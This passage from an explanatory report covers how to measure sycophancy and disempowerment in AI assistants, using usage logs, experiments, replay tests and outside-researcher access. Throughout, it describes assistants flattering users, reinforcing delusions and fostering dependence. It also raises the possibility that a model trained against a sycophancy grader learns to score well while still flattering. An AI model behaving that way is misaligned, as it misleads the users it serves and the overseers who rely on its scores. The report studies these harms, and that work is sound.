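If an assistant serves 200 of its 1,000 users badly, and half of those 200 leave within a month but only a tenth of the others do, the share of badly served users falls from 20% to 12% even though the assistant is no better. Attachment can bias the figures the other way. If 50 of 1,000 users depend on the assistant and all of them stay, while half of the other 950 leave, the share of dependent users rises from 5% to 9.5% with no new cases.

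Departure rates can also differ between early and late users. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2026), in *State of AI*, analysed logs from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Some early groups of users kept coming back, but later groups left at a high rate. Long-standing users are therefore a poor guide to how such a service treats newcomers.

Most people who stay say little about what they think of the answers. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by US volunteers, found a reaction to ChatGPT's answers in only 19% of political conversations. People who click thumbs up or thumbs down are also self-selected, and may click mostly when a conversation went notably well or badly.

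Some users are missing from the data entirely. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts that individuals usually manage for themselves. A study of workplace use may not fill the gap. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), on Microsoft's M365 Copilot, excluded educational institutions and data subject to the company's EU storage restrictions from its main sample of 105,000 conversations. Its comparison of industries included only companies with significant adoption and sustained activity, which rules out any company that tried the assistant and gave up.

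Leaving out minors is a more serious problem for questions of harm. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use excluded them, as co-author David Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025). Adam Raine, whose parents brought one of the California lawsuits, was 16 when he died, and the study cannot show how ChatGPT treats people his age.

Usage data also leaves out people who opt out of sharing their data or delete their conversations. Someone who has just confessed an affair has more reason to do either than someone who asked for a recipe. Published categories can also hide conversations that are in the data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content, although much other evidence shows that people use chatbots for it. The companies may have included it in a broader category such as content creation.

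### When the mix of conversations changes

An overall rate can also rise because people bring different subjects to the assistant. Suppose a model flatters users in 8% of personal conversations and 0.5% of technical ones, and goes on doing so at exactly those rates:

| Month | Personal share | Technical share | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 90% | 0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 1.25% |
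| June | 20% | 80% | 0.20 × 8% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 2.0% |

The overall rate has risen by 60%, but the model has not changed.

Standardisation removes this effect by applying one fixed mix to every month:

standardised rate = Σ (fixed share of each category × that month's rate in the category).

The rate is 1.25% in both months with January's mix and 2.0% in both with June's. Because the choice of mix affects the rate, a company has to publish the mix it uses and keep it the same.

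Shifts in how people use AI assistants can be large. Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of consumer ChatGPT use. If a behaviour were twice as common in non-work messages as in work messages, that shift alone would raise its overall rate by about 11%.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares several usage reports, computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, and Claude's use remained more technical than consumer ChatGPT's. Claude could therefore have a lower overall rate of flattery even if the two assistants were equally flattering on each kind of request.

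Standardisation can't correct for changes in the mix of conversations within a category. Suppose a fifth of the personal conversations in January come from people in crisis, and the model flatters them 20% of the time and everyone else 5% of the time. That gives the 8% in the table. If the crisis share doubles by June, the rate for personal conversations rises to 11% and the standardised overall rate rises from 1.25% to 1.55%, although the model still hasn't changed. Finer categories would help, but they contain fewer conversations and depend more on how the company defines them. In the Rutgers data, 10% of conversations are mainly about health, but a classifier that checks every conversation for any health content, including emotional support, finds it in 22%.

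Standardisation can also remove too much. If an update made the assistant so warm that people began to confide in it, the update partly caused the growth in personal conversations, and a fixed mix would hide that effect. The unadjusted 2.0% is still the right figure for how much flattery users receive. The standardised rate shows only whether the assistant responds differently to the same kinds of conversation.

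### The rise in rated Claude conversations

In the disempowerment study, Sharma and colleagues faced nearly all of these problems when they asked whether disempowerment potential was growing. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time, so they used rated conversations, which it keeps longer and which they had also used to analyze thumbs-up clicks. The sample contained 563,612 conversations, with about 43,000 from each month from October 2024 through October 2025 and 6,475 from part of November.

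The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs started to become more common in June, appeared in about 1% of conversations by August, and then partly declined.

That 1% is about 20 times the 0.048% that the study found in ordinary traffic in December 2025. The rate may have fallen in between, but Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing the two levels at all, because people choose which conversations to rate. They consider only the trend within the rated conversations informative.

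#### The rival explanations

A change in the mix of conversations is the obvious possible explanation for the rise. Software development's share of the rated conversations fell, while the shares of all six domains with the highest disempowerment potential grew. The researchers therefore looked within those six domains, which include mental health and personal relationships, and found that the rates had risen there as well, so the shift between domains cannot fully explain the rise. But like standardisation, this check doesn't account for changes within a domain. "Mental health", for example, covers both a question about sleep and a suicidal crisis, and the balance between them may have changed.

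Users also appeared more vulnerable over time, with moderate vulnerability reaching about 4% of rated conversations by November. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have grown more comfortable disclosing their troubles, or that more vulnerable people may have started to give ratings. They doubt that people's lives had become so much harder in a year. Someone who asked only for recipes in January may describe their marriage by June because they now trust the assistant. The assistant then has more opportunities to validate them, even if it would have answered the same questions in the same way in January.

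Another possibility is that better models gave people fewer failures to complain about, which left disempowering conversations as a larger share of the remaining ratings. In the study's data, thumbs up made up 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 and 83.7% a year later. For a rough estimate, suppose the number of thumbs up stayed the same and the whole change came from fewer complaints, none of them about conversations with disempowerment potential. Every 1,000 ratings would then shrink to about 904, and a rate of 4% would become 4.4%. A drop in complaints could therefore explain a modest rise, but not a doubling on its own.

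#### Why the researchers do not blame a model

The sharp increase followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the release alone cannot fully explain the trend, because the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release.

The gradual rise is weaker evidence in the models' favour than it may seem, because if a new model is warmer, people may take months to discover this and start confiding in it. Sharma and colleagues allow for such feedback loops, in which a release changes who uses Claude, who rates it and how they behave. The model would then be one cause of the change in users, not a competing explanation for the rise. The data fit both that account and one in which the new models behaved no worse than the old ones, so the refusal to assign blame is justified.

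Another analysis in the study shows how trends can mislead. If people like disempowering conversations, a domain might become more popular in the months when its conversations are more disempowering. The correlation between a domain's share of conversations and how disempowering they were was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. But any two quantities that both drift upwards over about 14 months will correlate strongly, and software's share was falling, which would make its correlation negative. Sharma and colleagues add that users could dislike disempowerment everywhere and still produce a positive correlation. If models became more disempowering, people would move away from the domains where they minded it most, and the domains where they minded it least would gain share.

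### What a work-only filter leaves out

Outsiders can sometimes check what a company's data choices exclude by applying the same choices to other data. The AI Observatory, a project led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, gathers conversations from seven earlier studies whose participants agreed to share them. It found that one company's work-only filter would drop about 48% of these conversations. The filter suits a study of jobs but not a study of flattery, because it removes the personal conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates.

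The collection has biases of its own. It holds 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users and 52 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. That is about five conversations per user and 470 per model, and few people still use some of those models. Volunteers who know that researchers will read their conversations may leave out the most private ones. The 48% is therefore good evidence that the filter removes a lot, but it could remove quite a different share of the company's own traffic. The collection is also too small to measure rare harms. At the disempowerment study's rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential, it would contain about 19 cases, spread over 52 models.

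The Rutgers panel is far larger, with 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults, but it too consists of volunteers, and it covers one product in one country. Donated conversations can be even less typical. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used transcripts that people had chosen to share from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. After the researchers removed very short conversations and role play unconnected to the user's real identity, 145 of 553 were left. The Replika conversations averaged 564 turns, but the median was 30, so a rate per turn would mostly reflect a handful of people.

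Whether and how a dataset is biased depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic says that public datasets lean towards casual use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that WildChat's users resemble the most active users of Bing Copilot. Even among occasional users, 14.5% of WildChat conversations were about programming, compared with 5.1% of Copilot conversations. Both descriptions can be accurate, since WildChat use may be more casual than Claude use but more technical than Copilot use.

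Surveys can help identify who is missing from chat logs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that within most of the tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of workers had adopted it. Chat logs contain nothing about the workers who hadn't, some of whom may have tried an assistant and disliked it.

### What observation can still establish

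Random assignment deals with confounding more reliably, but a company can learn something from ordinary usage data if it states its assumptions.

#### Bounds

A company can calculate the highest and lowest rates possible when some conversations are missing from its data. Suppose a filter drops 48% of conversations, and 1% of those it keeps show flattery. If none of the dropped conversations show flattery, the overall rate is 0.52 × 1%, or about 0.5%. If all of them do, it is 48.5%. The true rate must fall in that range, but the range is too wide to be very useful. If the company has reason to believe that the rate among the dropped conversations is at most 8%, the upper limit falls to 4.4%, and readers can judge that assumption. Grading a random sample of the dropped conversations would narrow the range much further.

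#### Comparisons within the same users

Following the same people over time removes the effect of traits that stay constant, such as personality. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* shows how much this can matter by comparing a daily sample of all Copilot conversations from April to September 2024 with the complete histories of 11,905 users. Across all users, messages per conversation rose about 1.5-fold. But among people active on 11 to 25 days, the number fell as they gained experience. Later arrivals behaved differently from earlier ones. Where individuals changed in the same direction as the whole population, the population's change was about three times as large.

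This makes it somewhat more likely that the Claude trend reflects a change in who uses Claude than growing trust among existing users. The comparison is loose because the study covered another product, did not measure how much people confided, and could have missed individuals who changed in opposite directions.

Comparing the same people before and after they start using an assistant does not remove the effect of other events in their lives. Someone may turn to an assistant in the week they lose their job and feel better two months later, as they would have anyway. In such a comparison, the recovery would look like an effect of the assistant. The comparison also leaves out people who stop using the assistant before the later measurement.

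#### Outcomes that should not change

A company can check for hidden differences by looking at something its model could not have affected, such as the first message a new user writes, before the assistant has said anything. If more of these messages mention distress after an update, the company is attracting different people, or something outside the product has changed. If first messages stay the same while later ones become more distressed, a change in who joins is a less likely explanation, and the assistant's replies are worth examining. Running this test on Claude's new users would help separate the explanations that Sharma and colleagues could not tell apart.

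#### Sensitivity to unmeasured causes

When a company can't measure a possible confounder, it can calculate how strong the confounder would have to be. Let R be the observed risk ratio, which is 20% ÷ 7.5%, or about 2.7, in the opening example. To explain it away completely, a hidden factor that was equally strongly linked to validation and to harm would need a strength of at least

R + √(R(R − 1)) ≈ 4.8.

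The factor would have to be 4.8 times as common among people who received a lot of validation, and make people 4.8 times as likely to end up worse off. Epidemiologists call this number the E-value. In the example, distress is six times as common among the validated users (60% against 10%) and raises the risk sixfold (30% against 5%), so distress alone could produce the whole difference. With an observed ratio of only 1.2, the E-value is about 1.7, and distress, loneliness or illness could easily exceed that.

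## Experiments that separate cause from correlation

Random assignment controls for hidden causes without having to measure them. Suppose the company in the distress example gave a more validating model to a randomly chosen half of its 1,000 users. Each half would contain about 100 of the 200 distressed people, and similar numbers of lonely or ill people. If one half then fared worse than the other by more than chance could plausibly explain, the model would be the cause.

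Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for an experiment. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collects the experience of 15 online platforms, cites a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, that varied how many advertisements people heard. Researchers also estimated the long-run effect from observational data using several sophisticated methods, but the estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

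### What random assignment leaves unfixed

A well-randomised test can still mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave some Bing users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. The bug caused both increases, so anyone who judged success by these measures would have kept it.

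Kohavi and colleagues recommend counting how often people come back, since satisfied users return. This measure works less well for an assistant, because people also return to one they depend on. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update had the same flaw as the Bing measures. A better test would also track later satisfaction or the rate of sycophantic replies, and the company would choose these measures before seeing any results.

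The company also has to assign each person, rather than each conversation, to a model, because someone who gets the flattering model on Monday and the frank one on Tuesday may still be acting on Monday's advice. And it has to count everyone it assigned, including those who leave. If dependent users stay with the flattering model but leave the frank one, comparing only the remaining users reintroduces selection bias.

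Kohavi and colleagues recommend checking the experiment system with continuous A/A tests, which give two random groups the same product. At the 5% significance level, about one test in 20 should show a significant difference by chance. A higher share suggests a fault in the system.

### Holdbacks, staggered releases and rollbacks

Most A/B tests on online platforms last between three days and three months. A short test can show whether a new model's replies are more flattering, but the consequences for users may take longer to appear. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effect of a ranking change on daily social media use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a one-week test would capture only about 15% of the final effect.

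A holdback lasts longer. The company releases the new model but keeps a small random group of users on the old one, perhaps for six months, then compares the two groups' satisfaction, friendships or sleep. Companies update their assistants often, so after six months the holdback usually measures the combined effect of several updates. The company also has to keep the old model running.

Sometimes a company releases an update to one region before another without randomising. It can then use difference in differences, which compares the change in the first region with the change in the second over the same period:

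effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

In this invented example, region A gets an update and later loses it, while region B keeps the old model throughout. Each figure is the share of advice conversations with sycophantic replies.

| | Before | After the update | After the rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 4.0% | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| Region B | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.6% |

The estimated effect is (6.5 − 4.0) − (5.5 − 5.0) = 2.0 percentage points. Looking only at region A would give 2.5 points, and comparing the regions only after the update would give 1.0.

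The method assumes that the figures for the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the update. If exams began in region A that week, students' anxious questions could produce the same result. The company can check whether the two regions followed similar trends in earlier months, but with only two regions it can't rule out a local event as the cause. Releasing the update to many regions in a random order would make the comparison much more reliable.

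The rollback provides a second comparison: (4.6 − 6.5) − (5.6 − 5.5) = −2.0 points. An effect that appears with the update and disappears when the update is withdrawn is harder to attribute to coincidence. Replies should change back at once, but users' habits and beliefs may not, so the model could still have caused a rise in dependence that persists after the rollback.

The GPT-4o episode would have made a poor experiment of this kind. The rollout took two days, which left little time to compare users who had the update with users who did not. OpenAI also changed the system prompt just before rolling the update back, so either step could have caused a drop in flattery.

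A comparison group matters because rates of misbehaviour can vary considerably even when the model stays the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across the company's GPT-5 models. For the typical kind, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though changes to system prompts may account for some of this variation. A researcher who only compared rates before and after a release could easily mistake such variation for the effect of the release.

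### What OpenAI measured for GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published figures from a live comparison with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these results:

| Measurement | GPT-4o | GPT-5 main model | GPT-5 thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Change in prevalence among free users | baseline | −69% | not given |
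| Change in prevalence among paid users | baseline | −75% | not given |

The offline scores are based on the models' answers to a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad reply. The main model scored 64% lower than GPT-4o. OpenAI measured the changes in prevalence on a random sample of assistant responses from early A/B tests and called these results preliminary.

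OpenAI did not disclose the number of responses sampled, the length of the tests, the margin of error or the prevalence under either model. A 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.031%. Without a margin of error, outsiders cannot tell whether paid users really saw a larger improvement than free users. Sampling by response also gives more weight to people who write a lot.

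The published figures also call for caution because OpenAI had scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. The model could have learned to score well while still flattering people in ways the grader did not detect. OpenAI did not disclose whether the same grader produced the published figures.

That explanation is unlikely to account for the whole improvement, because the human evaluators in Surge AI's blind comparison recorded a similar fall, of 78%. So there is good evidence that GPT-5's replies were less sycophantic. OpenAI's figures cover only the replies, so they don't show whether users were better off.

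### How many conversations a test needs

Severe harms require far larger samples. Suppose a company wants to detect a rise of a quarter in severe reality distortion potential, from the disempowerment study's 0.076% of conversations to 0.095%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of conversations needed in each arm of the test is

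n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With unrounded values, this gives

n = 7.849 × 0.0017085 ÷ 0.00019² ≈ 371,000.

The company would expect about 282 severe conversations with the old model and 353 with the new one. It would need only about 31,000 conversations per arm to detect a doubling of the rate.

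The formula treats every conversation as independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes m conversations and the correlation between them is ρ, the company has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, and each arm needs about 520,000 conversations.

Grader errors can increase the required sample size even more. The classifier from the earlier example catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations. Most of its flags would be false in both arms, making the difference between them harder to detect. Each arm would then need about 950,000 conversations, even with only one per user.

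An assistant with 100 million conversations a day could fill both arms of the basic test with less than 1% of one day's conversations. A start-up with 10,000 a day would need more than ten weeks. Running a test for longer doesn't always help. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for several of Bing's main measures did not shrink as a test went on.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

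Companies can test a new model without exposing anyone to it by having it continue past conversations. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic used its analysis tool to search conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and find those in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It then gave the new model part of each conversation, presenting the older model's replies as the new model's own.

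This technique, called prefilling, makes the test deliberately hard. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so a model that seems to have already told someone their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them has to contradict itself to give a fair answer. Anthropic had earlier said that such tests aim to find out whether Claude can correct course when a conversation has already become concerning.

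Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Claude Mythos Preview also improved, and both models were less sycophantic across all personal guidance. In one conversation, a user who wanted praise for their writing eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Sonnet 4.6 had given an overly flattering answer, but Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information.

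Replay tests every model on the same people with the same problems, so a shift in who uses Claude cannot explain the improvement, though it might have explained the rise in rated conversations. The cause of the improvement is less clear. Anthropic had trained both models on invented relationship scenarios that imitated the ways users push back, but much else had changed between generations, so it made no claim about how much that training contributed.

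If the test cases are conversations in which the old model flattered the user, even an unchanged model would tend to look improved, because it might not flatter the user on a second attempt. For a fair comparison, the old model has to answer again from the same point in each conversation. The resulting rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the cases were selected for past failures.

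Replay can't show how users would have reacted to the new model's answers. A more candid answer might have made someone reconsider, argue or take the question to a more flattering assistant. The later messages in the original conversation don't show this either, because the user was replying to the old model.

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation forecasts how common a behaviour will be by replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and it can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It did worse on the behaviours closest to user-pleasing manipulation. For replies by GPT-5.4 that encouraged emotional reliance, the forecast was 10.6 per 100,000, close to the previous model's 12.6, but the rate after release was 32.1. For replies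 that reinforced delusional or manic beliefs, the forecast was 3.1 and the rate after release was 5.2. The method's 92% success at predicting large changes comes from nine other categories, such as hate and harassment.

The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, rather than to the missing user reactions. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Replay is useful for rejecting a bad model early, but a live test is still needed to show whether people come to rely on a model that passes.

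### Predicting long-run effects from short tests

Social media and video platforms have spent years trying to predict long-run effects from tests that last a week or two. They often use a surrogate, a short-term measure that stands in for the long-term outcome. A surrogate index combines several. The company first uses past data to learn h(S), the average long-term outcome for users with short-term measurements S. It then estimates

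long-run effect = average h(S) with the new model − average h(S) with the old model.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this. Surrogacy means once you know S, also knowing which version a person had doesn't help you predict their long-term outcome. Comparability means the link between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in the past data as in the new test.

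Flattery can invalidate both. In the earlier invented example, 86% of users approved of the new model at once and 72% a week later, compared with 80% and 78% for the old one. If each extra point of immediate approval in past data came with 0.8 points of later approval, because good answers raised both, the index would predict later approval of about 83% for the new model. That is 11 points too high, because flattery raises immediate approval without the good advice that used to accompany it.

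Surrogates work well for many ordinary product changes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, though that figure is inflated by the many changes that had no detectable effect on either measure. Of the changes the index would have launched, 79% were also clear successes at 63 days, and it found 65% of all such successes. It never recommended a change that proved significantly harmful on the measured outcome. But that outcome was a 63-day average that included the first 14 days, and the surrogate was an earlier reading of the same measure. Both made the prediction much easier than predicting someone's well-being from their thumbs-up clicks.

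#### When the long run contradicts the short run

The platform experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted agreed that effects rarely change sign over time, with changes to content quality among the exceptions. The experts suspected that published accounts exaggerate reversals because they are interesting.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube instead demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

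Flattery, like clickbait, pleases at first and may disappoint later, so these cases are a reason to distrust a short test of a more flattering assistant. But they are only an analogy, and Sigerson and colleagues suggest only that chatbots may pose a similar problem. Both cases also measured activity, which eventually fell when quality was poor. If a flattering assistant makes people dependent, their activity might never fall, and even a two-year holdback would give misleading results if it tracked only use.

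#### Asking users

Surveys come closer to measuring what matters, but the answers are hard to change. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms can often change how many people say they have seen a particular kind of unwanted content, but satisfaction with the whole product seldom changes detectably. Ranking changes usually shift broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% power requires about 6,300 answers per arm, and detecting an effect of 0.01 requires about 157,000.

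A null result in such a survey is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially for small groups. Someone with an eating disorder, for example, may respond differently from others to a feed full of diet videos. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". An assistant company would probably learn more by asking users whether they had acted on advice they later regretted than by asking how satisfied they were with life.

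The wording of rating options matters too. Most people choose four or five on five-point scales, so YouTube once offered mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Users of a flattering assistant may rate it especially generously, and a scale with more favourable options would help to distinguish satisfied users from delighted ones.

### Assigning people to a more flattering model

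Live experiments can harm the people in them. In the power calculation, if the new model is worse, its arm will contain about 71 more severe conversations than the old model would have produced there. Most of those users would never learn they had been in a test.

The usual defence is that releasing the model untested would be worse. At 100 million conversations a day, the same rise would produce 19,000 extra severe ones daily. This argument is strong when the company doesn't know which model is better and would otherwise release the new one to everyone. Medical researchers call this uncertainty equipoise, and many regard it as a condition for randomising patients.

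The defence fails if the company already believes that one model is more flattering and assigns people to it only to learn how much damage it does. Platforms have run roughly similar experiments. Microsoft made Bing's results less relevant for some users, who at first worked harder to find things, then lost confidence and came back less often. Facebook left a group of users without some quality filters for two years. These experiments are a weak precedent for assistants, because worse search results mostly waste time, while an assistant that confirms a delusion can do lasting harm.

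Getting users' consent would address much of the objection. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial knew they were in a study. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users try a model before launch. But these volunteers may be unusually alert to flattery, and telling them what the test is about would make them more so. Researchers can instead tell people that they may receive different versions, and explain the difference afterwards.

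A company can also reverse the experiment by keeping most people on the current model and giving a random group a less flattering one. If that group fares better, the current model's flattery was doing harm, and the test exposed nobody to extra flattery. The early GPT-5 tests had roughly this form, since the comparison group kept GPT-4o. The test gets harder to justify the longer it runs, because once the benefit is clear, the company is withholding an improvement from most users. A franker model also carries risks, since some users have relied on a warm assistant through trauma or isolation.

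Whichever direction the test takes, the company should decide in advance how much harm would end it, and have someone outside the product team watch for that harm. Checking the results every day makes it more likely that chance alone will stop the test, but losing some of the company's time to a needless stop is less serious than harming users by stopping late.

Leaving out minors and people who show signs of crisis would protect those most at risk, but a reassuring result would then not apply to them. For these groups, a company would have to rely on replayed conversations and on trials with informed consent and clinical supervision. Such trials are too small to measure rare harms.

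## Who can see the data and under what limits

Only the company that runs an assistant can carry out most of the experiments and counts described so far, because it holds the ratings, conversations and usage records. Outsiders get part of this data if the company invites them, the law requires the company to share it, or users hand over their own chats.

### Who can compute each signal

| Signal | Company staff | Researchers the company invites | Regulators | Public | Main obstacle |
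|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | Yes | If the company shares them | On demand | Only published figures | The company keeps the clicks |
| Later satisfaction | Yes, if they survey users | If the company shares the answers | On demand, if the company has asked users | Only through studies of volunteers | Someone must link the later answer to the earlier conversation |
| Conversation themes, pushback, regret | Yes, mostly through automated tools | Totals and descriptions | On demand | Published totals, public datasets, donated chats | The text is private |
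| Retention and dependence | Yes | Rarely | On demand | Only published figures | It takes a record of each account over time |
| Complaints | Those sent to the company | Public ones | Those sent to them | Forums, court filings, records requests | Nobody knows how many harmed users stay silent |

"On demand" means that an authority has the legal power to ask and knows what to ask for. The US Federal Trade Commission used this power when it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. In the EU, very large platforms and search engines must give regulators data for supervision, according to *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (2025), a note by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis.

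Outsiders have the most trouble measuring users' later satisfaction and dependence. They can recruit volunteers and question them twice, as the UK AI Security Institute did, but they can't follow up with the people who used a particular model in a particular week.

### Retention, consent and sensitive information

Companies delete conversations, partly to protect users. Suppose a company deletes them after 30 days, and a user learns after ten weeks that the assistant was wrong to encourage them to stop a treatment. The company can still ask whether the user is satisfied, but it can't compare the answer with what the assistant said. It could instead grade each conversation before deleting it and keep only the grades. But then nobody could recheck a doubtful grade, and a record that a user may be delusional is itself sensitive.

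Consent is also unclear. For one study of its programming tool, Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only consumer users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Someone who agrees to that may not expect a model to grade their emotional state. Companies can reply that a published total reveals nothing about any one user, a good argument for large groups but a weaker one for small groups. People whom users describe in their conversations, such as a sister or former partner, have not consented to any use of their information.

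Outside researchers usually can't see business data. Anthropic's 2026 programme for them excluded data from its Team and Enterprise plans and from its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The results would therefore not show whether a coaching or companionship app built through the API flattered its users.

European law makes the most relevant conversations the hardest to study. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing data about health, religion, sex life and some other matters unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. People often bring these matters to an assistant when they want reassurance. A classifier that marks users as possibly psychotic also creates health data, so a company needs a legal basis even to count the people it may be harming. The European Data Protection Board brings together the national authorities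 that enforce the regulation. According to its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a very large platform that finds systemic risks in its service will probably have to carry out a formal data protection impact assessment. The guidelines have chapters on advertising, recommender systems and minors, but none on access for researchers.

### Why separate conversations hide gradual influence

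Investigators can usually recognise a request for help with a weapon from one transcript, but flattery often does its damage by repetition.

Suppose four users each have four conversations, and each conversation is graded for reality distortion potential. In one case, the first user's conversations are all graded none, the second's all mild, the third's all moderate and the fourth's all severe. In the other case, every user starts at none and moves up one grade with each conversation. Both cases produce four conversations at each grade, so a tally for the whole period would be the same. In the first case, the users may have arrived with their beliefs already formed. In the second, all four users reached the severe grade, and the assistant may have led them there.

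Sampling conversations at random breaks up these histories, even where no rule forbids linking a person's conversations. If a company samples one conversation in 1,000, a person with 40 conversations over two months has a 96% chance of not appearing and less than a 0.1% chance of appearing twice. To study gradual change, a company has to sample people rather than single conversations, and keep all of each person's conversations together.

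Companies have a good reason to avoid releasing linked conversations from the same user. One conversation about a divorce could belong to thousands of people, but a series that also mentions a profession, a town and a child's illness may fit only one. Anthropic assesses its releases against three criteria from the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation. Nobody should be able to single out one person's record, match it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual. A person's history over several months would fail the first criterion almost by definition. Anthropic's programme does not support longitudinal research, and the company says it would revisit its privacy assessment if that changed.

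But a company can link conversations internally without publishing anyone's history, as OpenAI did in its study of heavy voice users. To distinguish the two cases above, it could, for example, have a model grade each sampled person's conversations from their first and last weeks, then publish only the share of people whose grades worsened.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic's programme is the most detailed example of a company opening its usage data to others. Anthropic believes the programme was the first in which outside researchers ran public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

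The work began in February 2026 with three groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic chose them for expertise it lacked. It also already had relationships with them and trusted them to cope with the rough edges of a pilot. The studies then went through these steps:

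1. Each group proposed its own research questions, and Anthropic's staff helped to word them for the company's analysis tool.
2. Anthropic ran the questions on the public WildChat collection so that the groups could compare the answers with the text and revise their wording.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version.
4. Anthropic ran each study on a separate random sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.
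5. Its staff read every cluster description, altered or removed some, and sent the rest to the researchers.
6. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft with the company.

Stanford and Oxford studied conversations from Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code, but no outside researcher saw any conversations. METR sampled the weeks before and after a model release to compare the two periods, and the same design would suit a study of flattery. None of the three groups set out to measure sycophancy, although Oxford came close with its study of how people feel while using Claude.

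Anthropic disclosed how much it had held back from the open-ended results:

| Group | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude the facet that Anthropic withdrew entirely because of a suspected fault in the question. The company says it shared most descriptions of misuse and redacted only those explaining how users got around its safeguards. It gave the researchers a brief reason each time.

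These percentages are small, but they can still exceed the rate of a rare harm. Stanford's 4.28% is about 10,700 conversations. At the rate in the disempowerment study, severe reality distortion potential would appear in only about 190 conversations across the whole sample, so the missing clusters could contain every case. That is unlikely if Anthropic applied its stated rule, since evading a safeguard has little to do with being flattered, but the researchers had no way to check.

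#### The privacy audit

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with a threat model, which sets out the attacks the system should withstand. The Imperial team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more on request, to try to identify users.

Anthropic has since published an updated version of the threat model. It counts four outcomes as harms:

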